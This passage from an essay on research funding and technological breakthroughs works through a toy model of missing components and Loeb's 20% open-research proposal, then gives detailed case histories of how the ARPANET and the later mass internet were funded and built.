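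The lesson for targeted programmes is limited mainly because the goal-seeking rule was so crude, measuring distance in a straight line. Someone who knew part of the route could reward a robot for taking the necessary detour, and engineers do train robots on a series of increasingly difficult tasks. Lehman and Stanley reply that this requires knowing the intermediate steps in advance, which is hardest for the most ambitious goals.

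They did not claim that novelty search was better overall. They suggested using it to find a rough solution and then improving that solution by aiming at the goal. Bush had suggested a similar division of labour for new medical treatments.

### A model with a missing component

Relativity needed a dozen further discoveries before engineers could use it, and the laser needed better optical fibre. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how much such missing pieces matter.

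Suppose a technology needs five components. Researchers find each one independently at a rate of 0.1 a year, so any given component takes 10 years on average. While all five are missing, the combined rate is 0.5 a year and the first discovery takes an average of 2 years. With four missing, the next takes 1/0.4 = 2.5 years, and so on. The expected wait for all five is

1/0.5 + 1/0.4 + 1/0.3 + 1/0.2 + 1/0.1 ≈ 22.8 years.

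Nearly half of that time is the wait for whichever component comes last. A programme that triples the rate for all five cuts the total by two-thirds, to 7.6 years.

Now suppose nobody knows that the fifth component is needed. The programme raises the rate for the other four to 0.3 and leaves the fifth at 0.1. The calculation has three steps:

1. The four known components take 1/1.2 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.3 ≈ 6.9 years.
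2. The chance that the fifth is still missing by then is (1.2/1.3) × (0.9/1.0) × (0.6/0.7) × (0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.53.
3. If it is missing, it takes another 10 years on average. The total is therefore 6.9 + 0.53 × 10 ≈ 12.3 years.

Even a programme with a large gap in its knowledge saves more than ten years here. But spending more on the known components soon makes little difference. Speeding them up tenfold cuts the wait only to 10.3 years, and no amount of spending can cut it below 10.

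The model also suggests when to start a programme. If people know all five components, the programme does three years' work in every year it runs, so delay makes sense only if money will be easier to find later. If the fifth is unknown, a funder could wait until somebody happens to find it. On average, two of the other four would still be missing by then, and tripling the work on those would bring the total wait to 14.3 years. Waiting delays the technology by two years but halves the accelerated research the programme has to pay for. A funder in a hurry should therefore start at once, but one short of money might prefer to wait.

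Another reason to start early is that finding the known components may point to what is missing. In the model, finding one component gives no clue to the others, but Rosenberg observed that an invention often sets off a search for whatever would make it more useful. If completing the four known components revealed the missing one, and the programme then tripled the work on it too, the wait would fall from 12.3 years to 8.7.

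### Loeb's 20%

The astrophysicist Abraham Loeb proposed in *How to Nurture Scientific Discoveries Despite Their Unpredictable Nature* (2012) that funding agencies reserve a small fraction of their money, "say 20%", for open research at centres of excellence, with no goals set in advance. He accepted that most funding should still go to projects with specific aims, and gave the discovery of the Higgs boson as an example of what such projects can achieve.

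His main evidence was Bell Labs, which gave creative scientists freedom and produced the transistor, information theory and the solar cell. He also recalled that a NASA panel in the early 1960s turned down an X-ray telescope because it expected the telescope to see little except ordinary stars. When one flew about a decade later, astronomers found many unexpected X-ray sources, including black holes pulling in matter.

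Loeb offered no calculation for the 20%. His examples are famous successes, and some of them are poor examples of open research. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered the radiation left over from the Big Bang while trying to reduce the noise in an antenna at Bell Labs, so their discovery was a byproduct. The transistor was the case that persuaded Nelson that basic researchers often have practical problems in mind. A general objection, in an essay published by OpenMind, is that knowing unexpected benefits are likely "hardly constitutes a guide" to how large a subsidy should be.

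A simulation of research funding gives some support to spreading money widely. *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) modelled the careers of 1,000 people. A lucky event doubles a person's capital with a probability equal to their talent, and an unlucky one halves it. With no funding, 32% of the most talented people ended with more than they started with. Regular grants to the most successful quarter of the population raised this to 41%, while the same grants to a random quarter raised it to 68%.

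The result follows largely from the assumption that past success is mostly luck. It also concerns who should get the money, not whether funders should name a goal.

The five-component model comes closer to testing the share itself. Tripling the rate for the four known components adds 0.8 a year to the combined discovery rate. Suppose the programme moves part of that extra effort into open research, spread evenly over several subjects, one of which happens to be the missing component.

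| Subjects that open research covers | Share that gives the shortest wait | Shortest wait | Wait with a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 11.0 years | 11.1 years |
| 10 | 22% | 11.8 years | 11.8 years |
| 20 | 8% | 12.3 years | 12.3 years |
| 40 | 0% | 12.3 years | 12.6 years |

Loeb's figure is about right if there are ten subjects to cover and too high if there are forty. A real funder wouldn't know how many there are, because nobody knows where the missing component is. But the exact share makes little difference. Even with forty subjects, reserving 20% delays the technology by only about four months, and the model leaves out any benefit open research might have for other technologies. That makes 20% a reasonable guess, though 10% or 30% would be almost as easy to defend.

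## Case history: why the ARPANET was funded

The people who backed the ARPANET between 1963 and 1975 had several goals, although the arguments for and against naming a goal assume that a funder has only one. Most historians think ARPA built the network so that researchers could share expensive computers. But Stephen Lukasik, who ran the agency in the early 1970s, thinks ARPA funded it to meet military needs.

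### Two early attempts

ARPA's computing work began with a military assignment. Lukasik (2019) recounts in *Unpublished Autobiographical Essay of Steve Lukasik on His Accomplishments at ARPA* that the Pentagon's research chief, Harold Brown, gave the agency a task in command and control, the systems through which leaders direct their forces. Brown was thinking of nuclear weapons, but ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, interpreted the task as research on war games and on how people work with computers. In 1962 Ruina hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who became the first director of the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO).

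In April 1963 Licklider sent a rambling memo to the researchers he funded, addressing them as "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network". In one example, described by the history blog Technics History, he imagines analysing some data without a good program for plotting it. He searches the network and finds a program on a disc in Berkeley. The network then either sends his data there or brings the program to him. Licklider wanted this because each researcher needed more software and equipment than one person could create in a reasonable time.

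IPTO first tried to build such a network at the University of California, Los Angeles. It gave the university a contract to link three computer centres there with a machine a few miles away at the System Development Corporation, which ARPA also funded. The directors of the centres didn't trust one another and refused to let outsiders use their computers. IPTO did not fund the centres directly, so it could do little to change their minds, and nobody built the network.

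The second attempt was much smaller. In 1965 IPTO paid for an experiment by Tom Marill, who ran a struggling computer business, and Lawrence Roberts of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. A program in Massachusetts stopped halfway through a calculation, dialled a computer in California, used it to multiply some matrices, and then continued with the result. This worked, but far too slowly to be useful. Roberts cared about networks partly because he had written graphics software for a one-of-a-kind computer, and nobody elsewhere had a machine that could run it.

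### Taylor asks for a million dollars

Robert Taylor became head of IPTO in 1966. He had three terminals in his office, one for each of the three computers he used, because each terminal worked with only one computer. He also had a budget problem because each new research group wanted its own computer. A network might let ARPA buy some groups smaller machines, or none at all.

Taylor took the idea to Charles Herzfeld, by then ARPA's director. In an interview quoted in History of Computer Communications' *Planning the ARPANET*, Taylor remembered making two arguments. The first was that experts in California and Massachusetts could work together, which would produce an "amplification of ideas". The second was that a group of linked computers might be "fail-soft", meaning that it would keep working when some of its parts failed, and he thought the Defense Department would particularly like that.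 Herzfeld gave him about $1 million from another ARPA project.

Taylor liked to say that this took 20 minutes. Herzfeld told DARPA (2007) in an official interview that he doubted it took that long. But he said the two men had discussed the network many times before, so the decision was less impulsive than the story suggests.

The decision was also small by ARPA's standards. In his 2007 interview for DARPA, Lukasik put the agency's 1967 budget at $250 million, so Taylor's $1 million was about 0.4% of that. The nuclear test detection programme that Lukasik was then running cost $50 million. The network later cost more, and Roberts recalled planning to spend millions, but the first payment was small enough that Herzfeld did not need a grand purpose to justify it.

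Taylor wanted Roberts to manage the project, but Roberts kept refusing. Taylor then noticed that ARPA supplied about 51% of the funding for Lincoln Laboratory, where Roberts worked. At Taylor's request, Herzfeld telephoned the laboratory's director and suggested that it would be in everyone's interest for Roberts to move to Washington. Roberts accepted about a month later. Many of the research groups were also unenthusiastic, because they didn't want strangers using their computers. But ARPA was paying for those computers, which gave it the influence it had lacked at UCLA.

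### How packet switching works

A telephone call keeps a line open throughout. Computers send data in short bursts with long gaps between them, so an open line would be idle most of the time. Dialling again for every burst was too slow. Roberts found that automatic equipment needed about 20 seconds to make a connection, while somebody at a terminal needed a response within a second. Connecting every pair of computers directly would have taken 120 lines for 16 sites and 4,950 for 100.

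Packet switching lets many computers share a few lines. On the ARPANET it worked as follows:

1. A computer passes its message to a smaller computer at the same site, called an interface message processor (IMP).
2. The IMP cuts the message into packets of roughly a thousand bits. It labels each one with its destination and adds a code for detecting errors.
3. The IMP sends each packet to a neighbouring IMP, which stores it, checks it for errors and forwards it towards its destination. If a line is busy or broken, the packet can take another route.
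4. The last IMP reassembles the message and gives it to the receiving computer.

The computer designer Wesley Clark suggested the separate IMPs at a meeting of ARPA's contractors. Until then, according to Taylor, Roberts had been thinking of one large machine in the middle of the country that would control everything. Clark's design was easier to manage because engineers could build the network without redesigning the very different computers it connected.

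Packet switching came from outside ARPA. Paul Baran had proposed it at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Donald Davies had proposed it at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In October 1967 Davies's colleague Roger Scantlebury presented the British design at a conference in Tennessee where Roberts also presented his. Scantlebury reported afterwards that the British ideas seemed more advanced than anything proposed in the United States.

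Roberts adopted the word "packet" and also adopted much faster lines. He had planned to use lines that carried 2,400 bits a second, which would take 0.42 seconds to transmit a 1,000-bit packet. Each IMP must receive a whole packet before forwarding it, so crossing three such lines would take 1.25 seconds, which is already too slow for someone at a terminal. At the 50,000 bits a second that Roberts chose, the same journey takes 0.06 seconds.

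### The contract and the handover

Roberts stated the ARPANET's purpose in an ARPA programme plan dated 3 June 1968, quoted in Living Internet's *Lawrence Roberts Manages The ARPANET Program*. He wrote that computers serving many users at once already let hundreds of people share hardware and software, and that a network of them would allow "resource sharing between thousands of users".

ARPA then invited companies to bid. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports more than 100 responses, though IBM and Control Data chose not to bid. In the summer of 1968, Severo Ornstein, an engineer at the Massachusetts firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), read ARPA's request and told his boss that BBN could probably build the network, but "I can't see what one would want such a thing for." BBN, which had started out in acoustics, won the contract that December.

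BBN installed the first IMP at UCLA in September 1969 and three more by the end of the year, on schedule. Hauben's *The Birth and Development of the ARPANET* reports that the network had 40 nodes by September 1973 and carried 2.9 million packets a day.

By this time ARPA was under pressure to show results. Lukasik recalled that in 1967 the Pentagon's research chief, John Foster, complained that nothing was coming out of the agency and that it had become a second National Science Foundation. As director, Lukasik wanted to take the network away from its creators, "who would have liked to research it forever", and give it to people who would use it. That would also free money for new projects.

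The ARPANET began as one office's experiment, but in 1975 the Defense Communications Agency, which ran long-distance communications for the armed forces, took it over. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the takeover to the growth of military traffic. Military organisations had been joining in large numbers since 1972, and they had to help pay for the network by buying their own IMPs.

### Baran and the nuclear myth

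According to the National Research Council, it is a myth that ARPA built the network to survive a nuclear war. The Council thinks this popular story probably comes from Baran's work at RAND, which the US Air Force funded.

In the early 1960s Baran worried that a Soviet first strike could cut American leaders off from their missiles. He reasoned that leaders who knew they could still order retaliation would be less likely to rush into war. He proposed a network with no centre, in which each node was linked to several neighbours. Computers would divide messages into blocks that could travel by different routes. He described the design in 11 volumes and left most of it unclassified, because he thought the world would be safer if the Soviets built something similar.

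RAND formally proposed the system to the Air Force in 1965. The Air Force was keen, but the telephone company AT&T insisted that it could not work. The job would have gone to the Defense Communications Agency, which Baran thought lacked the technical ability to do it. He preferred no network to a bad one that would discredit the idea, so the project went no further. Ten years later the same agency took charge of the ARPANET.

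Baran planned a network that could survive a nuclear attack, but nobody built it. The plan's influence on the ARPANET is hard to measure. Roberts used Baran's routing method as a starting point for his own, but he said that Baran's work had supported the development of packet networks in general without sparking it. Roberts had an interest in saying so, since he had led the rival project. But his first network experiment came from Licklider's ideas and his own stranded software, and he did not discuss the network in detail with Baran until the 1967 conference.

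Baran and Davies had both proposed packet switching before the ARPANET existed, and the network's first four nodes already used it. But DARPA's short official history, *ARPANET*, has added to the confusion by presenting the method as a response to problems that arose as more computers joined the network, since the failure of one node might have brought everything down.

### Did ARPA pay for sharing or for command and control?

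Lukasik, who had signed most of the cheques, gave a more careful account than the popular myth in his 2011 article *Why the Arpanet Was Built*. He wrote that the goal was to use new computer technology for command and control, including control of nuclear forces that could survive an attack, and to improve military decisions generally. The article also reports that Ivan Sutherland, who ran IPTO between Licklider and Taylor, thought a defence network should be able to "survive a bombing raid".

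Technics History argues the opposite, that the ARPANET "had no real military justification" and that IPTO built it only for its own researchers. On this account, ARPA's leaders occasionally mentioned survivable systems when they had to defend the network to Congress or the Secretary of Defense.

The two sides are partly describing different people.

| Person | Role | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
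| Brown | Pentagon research chief | Nuclear command and control | Lukasik's later account |
| Licklider | Head of IPTO, 1962–64 | Sharing programs and computers | His 1963 memo |
| Taylor | Head of IPTO from 1966 | Sharing computers and expertise, with some military benefit | His later recollections |
| Herzfeld | ARPA director, 1965–67 | Helping scientists and, in the long run, command and control | His 2007 interview |
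| Roberts | Programme manager | Sharing resources among thousands of users | His 1968 plan |
| Lukasik | ARPA deputy director from 1967, then director | Survivable nuclear control, and getting the network into use | His later accounts |

The memo and the plan, both written before the network existed, stress sharing. The table's statements about command and control are recollections from decades later. They may be accurate, but people tend to remember the purposes that turned out to matter.

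Lukasik's reasoning also came too late to explain why ARPA started funding the network. Herzfeld approved the money in 1966, but Lukasik says in his autobiographical essay that he dug out the old command and control assignment "by 1967" and then connected it with packet networks himself, because IPTO's staff had not told him about it. His reasoning can explain why ARPA kept paying while the Vietnam War squeezed its budget. In his interview for DARPA, he said the ARPANET "had several rationales" and listed sharing computers, databases and software, without mentioning nuclear command.

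Herzfeld is the better witness for a military purpose, since he made the decision to fund the network. He told DARPA that the agency worked on it partly to help scientists and partly because it expected military command and control to benefit in time. He has also firmly denied that ARPA started the network to create a command system that could survive a nuclear attack. The two statements are compatible, because ARPA could expect the network to become useful to the military without designing it for that purpose.

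ARPA's orders can't settle whether command and control was the working goal, because every order had to state what good the project would do for the country's defence. What the agency did is a better test. If command and control had been the goal, it would presumably have connected some military headquarters early on. The first 15 nodes were at universities, research institutes, contractors and a NASA centre. Several of these did defence work, but none was a military command. Lukasik himself remembered perhaps one military organisation among the first 20 sites. Security was also loose. One early user, whom Hauben quotes, recalled that people could get into one another's machines "with a minimum of hassle".

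The accounts mostly describe different levels of the same organisation. The Pentagon had given ARPA a computing budget because it wanted better command and control, and the agency's leaders expected the network to eventually help with that. Taylor and Roberts, who decided what to build, wanted to connect researchers. The sources do conflict over whether the military purpose was sincere. Technics History probably goes too far here, because both Taylor and Herzfeld said they had some military benefit in mind. But that benefit had little visible effect on the design or choice of sites.

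### What people did with it

Sharing computers never became the main use. Many researchers had wanted ARPA to buy them a new machine and were not pleased to borrow one by telephone line. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the heaviest early users included scientists who had changed jobs and logged in to use the software at their old universities. In one of the successes, ARPA's seismologists used the network to bring data from Norway, Montana and elsewhere to a centre in Virginia, where the data helped them tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes.

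The network's most popular use was email, which had not been part of the plan. BBN's Ray Tomlinson had already written a program that let users of one computer leave messages for each other. In 1972 he adapted it to work across the network, which the National Research Council describes as a simple exercise. A 1974 study by the research company Mitre found that email made up about three-quarters of the network's traffic. Traffic share is only a rough measure of value, since one session on a rare supercomputer might be worth more than hundreds of messages. But ARPA's 1978 completion report called the success of network mail the "largest single surprise" of the programme.

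Licklider and a colleague, Albert Vezza, later explained why people liked email. Users could write tersely and make typing mistakes, even to someone senior, without giving offence. Unlike a telephone call, a message left a record, and the recipient didn't have to be available at the time. Lukasik helped email spread inside ARPA. He talked more to the offices on the network, so the others wanted to join.

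Email should have been only partly a surprise. Computers with many users already had messaging programs, which people had taken to quickly. *The Computer as a Communication Device*, a 1968 paper by Licklider and Taylor, predicted that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face. Taylor had also told Herzfeld that the network would help distant experts work together. But Licklider and Taylor had not asked anyone to write an email program, and they expected shared computers to matter more.

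### Which origin fits the ARPANET

The ARPANET is best classified as a technology built deliberately for a much narrower use than networks later had. Taylor asked for money to build a computer network, Roberts wrote a plan for one, and BBN delivered it on time, so it was a targeted programme. The use named in the plan was sharing resources among researchers.

There is a case for each of the other labels:

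- **Aiming at the transformative effect.** Licklider's ambitions were far larger than the project's. Herzfeld called him "our prophet" and told the Internet Hall of Fame that he had "signed onto his vision from the beginning". But Licklider left ARPA in 1964, and nobody asked Herzfeld for a million dollars to transform society.
- **Byproduct.** Brown wanted nuclear command and control, and his assignment led to a network for computer scientists. Seen from his office, the ARPANET was close to a byproduct. The label fits badly for the people who chose to build it, because the network was exactly what they were trying to make.
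- **Undirected research.** The computer scientist Alan Perlis praised ARPA for bringing good people together without dictating what they should work on. That describes much of IPTO's early funding, but the ARPANET had a specification and a contractor.

Email was a byproduct of the ARPANET, although Tomlinson wrote it deliberately. The ARPANET is therefore a poor match for Apollo, with which President Trump grouped the internet. Apollo put astronauts on the Moon as promised, but most ARPANET users wrote to each other instead of using the network for the purpose that had justified it.

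## Case history: how a research network became the mass internet

In the early 1970s, the ARPANET served only researchers funded by the Defense Department. Over the next two decades, a network that anybody could join replaced it. Several funders paid for the steps in between, each for its own reasons.

### Joining the Defense Department's own networks

By 1973 DARPA, known as ARPA until the year before, was supporting four kinds of packet network, according to Defense Media Network's *A DARPA Perspective on the Development of the Internet*. The ARPANET ran over telephone lines, but others sent packets by radio or satellite, which suited the armed forces because ships and tanks move. The networks differed in speed, delay and how often they lost data, and they had no common way to exchange packets.

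Robert Kahn at DARPA and Vinton Cerf at Stanford University worked out the basic design of a solution in about six months. It became TCP/IP, a pair of protocols (sets of rules for exchanging data) that the internet still uses. TCP/IP works like this:

1. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) software on the sending computer divides the data into numbered pieces.
2. The Internet Protocol (IP) software puts each piece in a packet with the addresses of the sender and the receiver, in a format that every network accepts.
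3. The local network carries the packet in its own way to a gateway, a computer that belongs to two networks. The gateway reads the address and passes the packet to the next network.
4. TCP on the receiving computer puts the pieces in order and acknowledges them. If no acknowledgement comes back, the sender transmits the piece again.

The computers at the two ends check that data arrives intact, so the networks in between can be unreliable, and their owners can join without rebuilding them. DARPA needed this because its own networks had so little in common. A method that could join those networks could join almost any others, so a fairly narrow military problem led to a very general design.

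The internet's designers were not planning for a mass network. Leiner, Cerf and colleagues (1997) recall in *A Brief History of the Internet* that the original addresses allowed for only 256 networks, because the designers expected a small number of large national ones. By April 1995 the main American backbone connected more than 50,000 networks.

DARPA moved the ARPANET to TCP/IP in 1983. It also paid the University of California, Berkeley, to build networking into a version of the Unix operating system. The National Research Council reports that researchers adopted this version quickly because they could read and change its code and run it on fairly cheap machines. By the early 1980s, most computers in research laboratories could use TCP/IP.

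### From computer scientists to every campus

Most academics still had no network to use, because DARPA limited the ARPANET to its own contractors and a few others. In 1981 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, made a grant for a separate network called CSNET. According to the NSF's *A Brief History of the NSF and the Internet* (2003), CSNET was meant to serve all university computer scientists.

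NSF started its next network, NSFNET, because supercomputers were scarce. The agency was paying for five supercomputer centres and wanted researchers elsewhere to be able to use them. It first tried to extend the ARPANET, and in 1985 gave DARPA $4 million to connect 40 colleges and universities. Frazer reports in *NSFNET*, the project's final report, that bureaucracy at the Defense Communications Agency, which by then ran the ARPANET, delayed completion until 1990. The ARPANET was closing down that year, so engineers installed and removed some of the new equipment in the same week.

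By then NSF had built its own network. The first NSFNET backbone opened in 1986 and linked the five centres and an atmospheric research laboratory. Dennis Jennings, who ran the programme, chose TCP/IP. The choice was controversial because many governments and companies expected a rival set of international standards called OSI to replace it. Traffic overwhelmed the backbone within a year. NSF then hired Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a faster one with IBM and the telephone company MCI.

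The network's purpose widened as it grew. Stephen Wolff, who took over from Jennings in 1986, told one of the engineers soon after arriving that he did not want a network only for supercomputer centres. The 1987 plan was to connect research and education generally. Supercomputers remained part of the justification, however. The National Research Council's *Realizing the Information Future* (1994) lists eventual access to them among the aims of the Connections programme, through which NSF helped individual universities join.

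NSF paid for the backbone and left regional networks to connect the campuses. It gave these networks grants, but Wolff admitted that the money was not enough to build them. His colleague Jane Caviness told the networks' managers that they would have to find the rest however they could. Many looked for business customers.

Traffic on the backbone grew by more than 10% a month, doubling about every seven months. The backbone connected 217 networks in July 1988 and 50,766 in 93 countries by the end of April 1995. Merit and its partners raised the backbone's speed from 56,000 bits a second to 1.5 million in 1988 and 45 million in 1991. Engineers sometimes worked more than a hundred hours a week on the second upgrade, because nobody had run a packet network at that speed before.

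### How the ban on commercial use ended

NSF allowed only traffic that supported research and education, which became awkward once companies wanted to join. Ellen Hoffman, a manager at Merit, asked what a regional network with 30 universities should do if Ford wanted a connection. It could build a second network for Ford alone or let the company use the existing one.

The ban was eased in stages. In 1988 Cerf got permission to connect MCI Mail, a commercial email service, to the internet, and other email companies soon followed. He told Defense Media Network that until 1989 customers could buy networking equipment but not internet service, because only people with a government research sponsor could get it. New companies then built their own backbones to carry business traffic and connected them. NSF relaxed its rules in March 1991, according to Living Internet.

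In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI set up a company, ANS, to run the NSFNET backbone and sell service to businesses. Its competitors complained that NSF was subsidising a rival, while universities worried that their service would get worse or cost more. Congress held hearings and NSF's inspector general investigated. NSF eventually decided to leave the business. It arranged exchange points where commercial networks could connect, and gave the regional networks four years of shrinking grants to buy commercial service. The NSFNET backbone closed on 30 April 1995.

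Wolff later said he had wanted commercial traffic because more customers would bring "the cost down for everybody, including the academic community", which he thought was NSF's job. So even the decision that opened the internet to the public had the narrower purpose of making networking cheaper for universities.

Greenstein (2011), in *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations*, thinks the ban kept out the people most likely to try selling things online, so when the commercial internet arrived, NSF's managers had little idea which uses would appeal to the public.

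### The Web and Mosaic

The most appealing use came from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Many of its researchers stayed only a couple of years and took much of what they knew about their projects with them when they left. In 1989 Tim Berners-Lee, a programmer there, proposed a system of linked documents to help colleagues find information. He and Robert Cailliau developed it into the World Wide Web. Each document had a unique address, and a program called a browser could fetch it from whichever computer held it.

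Douglas Engelbart had demonstrated links between documents in the 1960s with money from ARPA and NASA, but only on a single computer. Berners-Lee could build on a network that already reached thousands of institutions. He thought the problem extended beyond CERN, which his proposal described as a miniature of what the rest of the world would be like in a few years. But CERN was paying him to help physicists. It gave the software away in April 1993.

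Most early browsers were hard to install or showed only text. Marc Andreessen, a student, and Eric Bina, a programmer, wrote a better one called Mosaic at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, one of the five centres NSFNET had been built to reach. Andreessen later said the centre had money and staff to spare because ordinary workstations were taking over some work that had once needed a supercomputer. Mosaic, released in 1993, displayed pictures alongside text and let people follow links by clicking on them.

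The Web's share of traffic on the NSFNET backbone rose from about 0.1% in March 1993 to about 1% in September. If total traffic was still growing by 10% a month, Web traffic rose about 18-fold in those six months. Robert Zakon's widely used internet timeline gives the Web a growth rate of 341,634% for 1993, but the figure is that high mostly because the Web started near zero. In April 1995, the backbone's last month, the Web overtook file transfer in number of packets.

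Mosaic was a byproduct of NSF's supercomputer programme. Its developers wrote it deliberately, but NSF, which paid for the work, had not asked for it. The Web was built as a tool for a narrower use than a mass medium, and its funder had no programme to build one.

### What the public paid

NSF invested about $200 million in internet technology between roughly 1985 and 1995, according to Greenstein. He knew of no precise figure for DARPA, but its computing office spent no more than about $500 million on all its projects from 1963 to 1986. In a later talk in *Social Returns to Public Investment in Human Capital & Infrastructure* (2016), he put the cost at roughly $200 million for each agency, or $400 million altogether.

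Estimates for the separate parts are less consistent. In *Amount of funding from ARPA?*, a discussion on an email list for internet historians, Cerf (2009) guessed that the ARPANET had cost $50 million to $70 million. He said DARPA's radio, satellite and internet programmes could increase the total, but the next day said his estimate had included them. In the same discussion, Press (2009) gave a figure of $25 million from an older official history, and later conceded that it must be based on a narrow definition.

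| Step | Main funder | Immediate purpose | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET | DARPA | Sharing computers among its researchers | $25m to $70m |
| TCP/IP | DARPA | Joining its own networks | No separate figure |
| CSNET | NSF | Connecting computer scientists | $5m |
| NSFNET backbone, 1987–95 | NSF | Reaching supercomputers, then serving research and education | $57.9m, plus $5m from Michigan |
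| University and international links | NSF | Bringing more institutions onto the network | $36.6m |
| The Web | CERN | Helping physicists find information | No separate figure |
| Mosaic | NSF, through a supercomputer centre | Making the Web easier to use | No separate figure |

NSF's items in the table add up to about $100 million, half of Greenstein's figure. The regional networks probably account for some of the difference. None of these totals includes what universities spent on their own equipment, or the staff and machines that IBM and MCI contributed beyond what their agreements required. The totals also leave out DARPA's failed computing projects, whose cost should be counted if nobody could have known beforehand which projects would succeed.

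Even so, the internet was cheap. Press puts the cost of SAGE, a computer system that the US Air Force began building in the 1950s to warn of Soviet bombers, at $8 billion, or 20 times Greenstein's total before adjusting for inflation. By 2006 American companies were earning $39 billion a year from selling internet access alone. Greenstein estimated that Apache, a free program for running websites, was worth between $2 billion and $12 billion, and thought this alone would have justified the public investment.

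But no official made that calculation in advance. DARPA judged its projects by technical standards, and both agencies invested to solve their own problems. The returns are real, but they are poor evidence of what anyone intended. Greenstein calls the economic case for the spending an after-the-fact rationalisation.

### Rivals that aimed closer to the public

Several other networks were running or being built in the same years, and some were more directly intended to provide a public service than the ARPANET was. They give a rough idea of what might have happened without DARPA and NSF.

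| Rival | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain | Donald Davies proposed a national data network in 1965 | The laboratory built a network only for its own site |
| CYCLADES, France | Linking computers at research centres and government bodies | Ran from 1973, but lost its funding in 1978 |
| X.25 networks, from 1976 | Public data services sold by telephone companies | Businesses used them for decades, but IP displaced most of them |
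| Minitel, France | A directory and other services in ordinary homes | Millions of users in the 1980s, closed in 2012 |
| IBM's Systems Network Architecture (SNA), from 1974 | Connecting IBM customers' own machines | Billions of dollars in annual revenue by the late 1980s, then decline |

The British and French research networks failed because they lacked support, not because their designs were worse. Davies never got the money for a national network, and the French telephone authority preferred its own X.25 service to CYCLADES, which Louis Pouzin led. Davies was one of the inventors of packet switching, and Pouzin made the computers at the ends responsible for reliable delivery, a principle Kahn and Cerf also used in TCP/IP.

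The economists David Mowery and Timothy Simcoe compared these efforts in *Is the Internet a US Invention?* (2002). They attributed much of the American lead to the scale of the ARPANET, which was larger than its British and French counterparts and included a more varied group of institutions. This sped up work on applications. They also credited conditions that had little to do with DARPA, such as a large domestic market, venture capital, and antitrust and telephone policies that helped new companies compete.

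The National Research Council's review of federal computing research also concludes that the early ARPANET community gave IP an important lead over competing approaches. The network was also free to use. Steve Crocker, a former DARPA manager quoted in Fidelman's *History of the Economics of the Internet?* (2026), recalled that the agency paid for the lines and switches and that there were no monthly or usage charges. X.25 services usually charged for connection time or data sent, which discouraged people from experimenting.

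IBM had plenty of money and customers, and in the mid-1980s hundreds of thousands of its employees used its internal network for email and files. But its proprietary products were so successful that it had little reason to promote an open alternative. By 1986 most campus networks used TCP/IP, and IBM's large machines did not work well with them. Al Weis, an IBM researcher, said the company joined the NSFNET project partly to learn how to fix this.

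Minitel is the most interesting rival because the French government came much closer to aiming at a transformation. In 1978 the senior officials Simon Nora and Alain Minc told the president in a widely read report that combining computers with telecommunications would change French society, and that the state should take the lead. The telephone authority then gave households small terminals in place of paper directories. By the end of the 1980s, millions of people were using them to look up numbers, buy train tickets and exchange messages, several years before most Americans had heard of the internet.

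This is better evidence for the speed claim than anything in the American story. A programme that set out to put online services in ordinary homes did so about a decade early. But the telephone authority controlled the network and the billing, and the terminals could not run new software, so users could not turn Minitel into something its planners hadn't thought of. On the internet, Berners-Lee could add the Web without asking the network's operators.

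The rivals are an imperfect counterfactual because they were not independent of the internet or of one another. CSNET sent some of its traffic over public X.25 networks, and TCP/IP borrowed from CYCLADES. The countries also differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate DARPA's contribution. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that people would have gone without online services if DARPA had never funded a network. But a single open network might have arrived much later or not at all. Greenstein notes that no private firm had invested in open public protocols, and the companies that sold network services had good reasons not to.

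### Nobody's programme goal

Some writers think this history gives government too much credit. Langlois (2015), in *The Internet as Collective Invention*, argues that government influence was varied and uncoordinated, and that the internet emerged spontaneously as many people shared their improvements. Gordon Crovitz went further in the *Wall Street Journal*. He called it an urban legend that the government launched the internet, and stressed research at Xerox. Scientific American's *Yes, Government Researchers Really Did Invent the Internet* replied that he had misunderstood the technology. Xerox did develop Ethernet, which connects computers within a building, without direct government money. But Ethernet built on a Hawaiian radio network that ARPA had funded, and it did not do the job of TCP/IP.

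Langlois has a stronger case. Greenstein also calls the early internet a collective invention, and thinks the Manhattan Project and Apollo are poor models for it because it did not come from a single urgent project in a single laboratory. Yet he describes agencies that paid for the work over many years and brought the researchers together. The process was spontaneous only in that no one planned all of it, since the separate parts had budgets, managers and stated purposes.

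The internet therefore fits neither side's usual account. It took more than 25 years of deliberate public funding, so it was not an accident. But each programme aimed at a narrower use, and no funder made the mass internet its programme goal, let alone later effects such as online shopping or the use of web text to train AI. This refutes the claim that a transformative effect happens only if somebody aims at it, at least for effects of this size. It remains unclear whether the internet would have emerged without any targeted programmes, because public money contributed to almost every step.

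The best objection is that Licklider foresaw much of the mass internet. In a 1968 paper, he and Taylor predicted subscriptions to financial advice and news of cultural events, and online communities of people with common interests. They also asked whether being online would be a privilege or a right. Taylor was running ARPA's computing office at the time, and Licklider returned to run it in 1974 and 1975, while researchers were developing TCP/IP. So the people with this vision controlled the money, and they may have described it more modestly to their superiors.

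DARPA and NSF did not run their networks as though they were meant for everybody. DARPA kept most academics off the ARPANET, and NSF kept businesses off its backbone until the 1990s. Kahn said DARPA "would never have funded a computer network in order to facilitate e-mail", which was the part of Licklider's vision that people took to first. These rules don't prove that nobody had larger hopes, because the agencies could not lawfully fund everything their staff wanted. Wolff clearly had such hopes, since he expanded a supercomputer network to cover all of higher education, but he was still thinking of universities.

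Licklider's foresight refutes the strongest version of the surprise claim, because at least two people described many of the internet's effects decades ahead. His foresight probably also influenced which researchers ARPA hired and what they thought worth trying. He correctly predicted the uses but did not know how the public would get them, and the Web came from a laboratory he had never funded.

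## Case histories compared: steam, electricity, ammonia, flight, nuclear energy and computing

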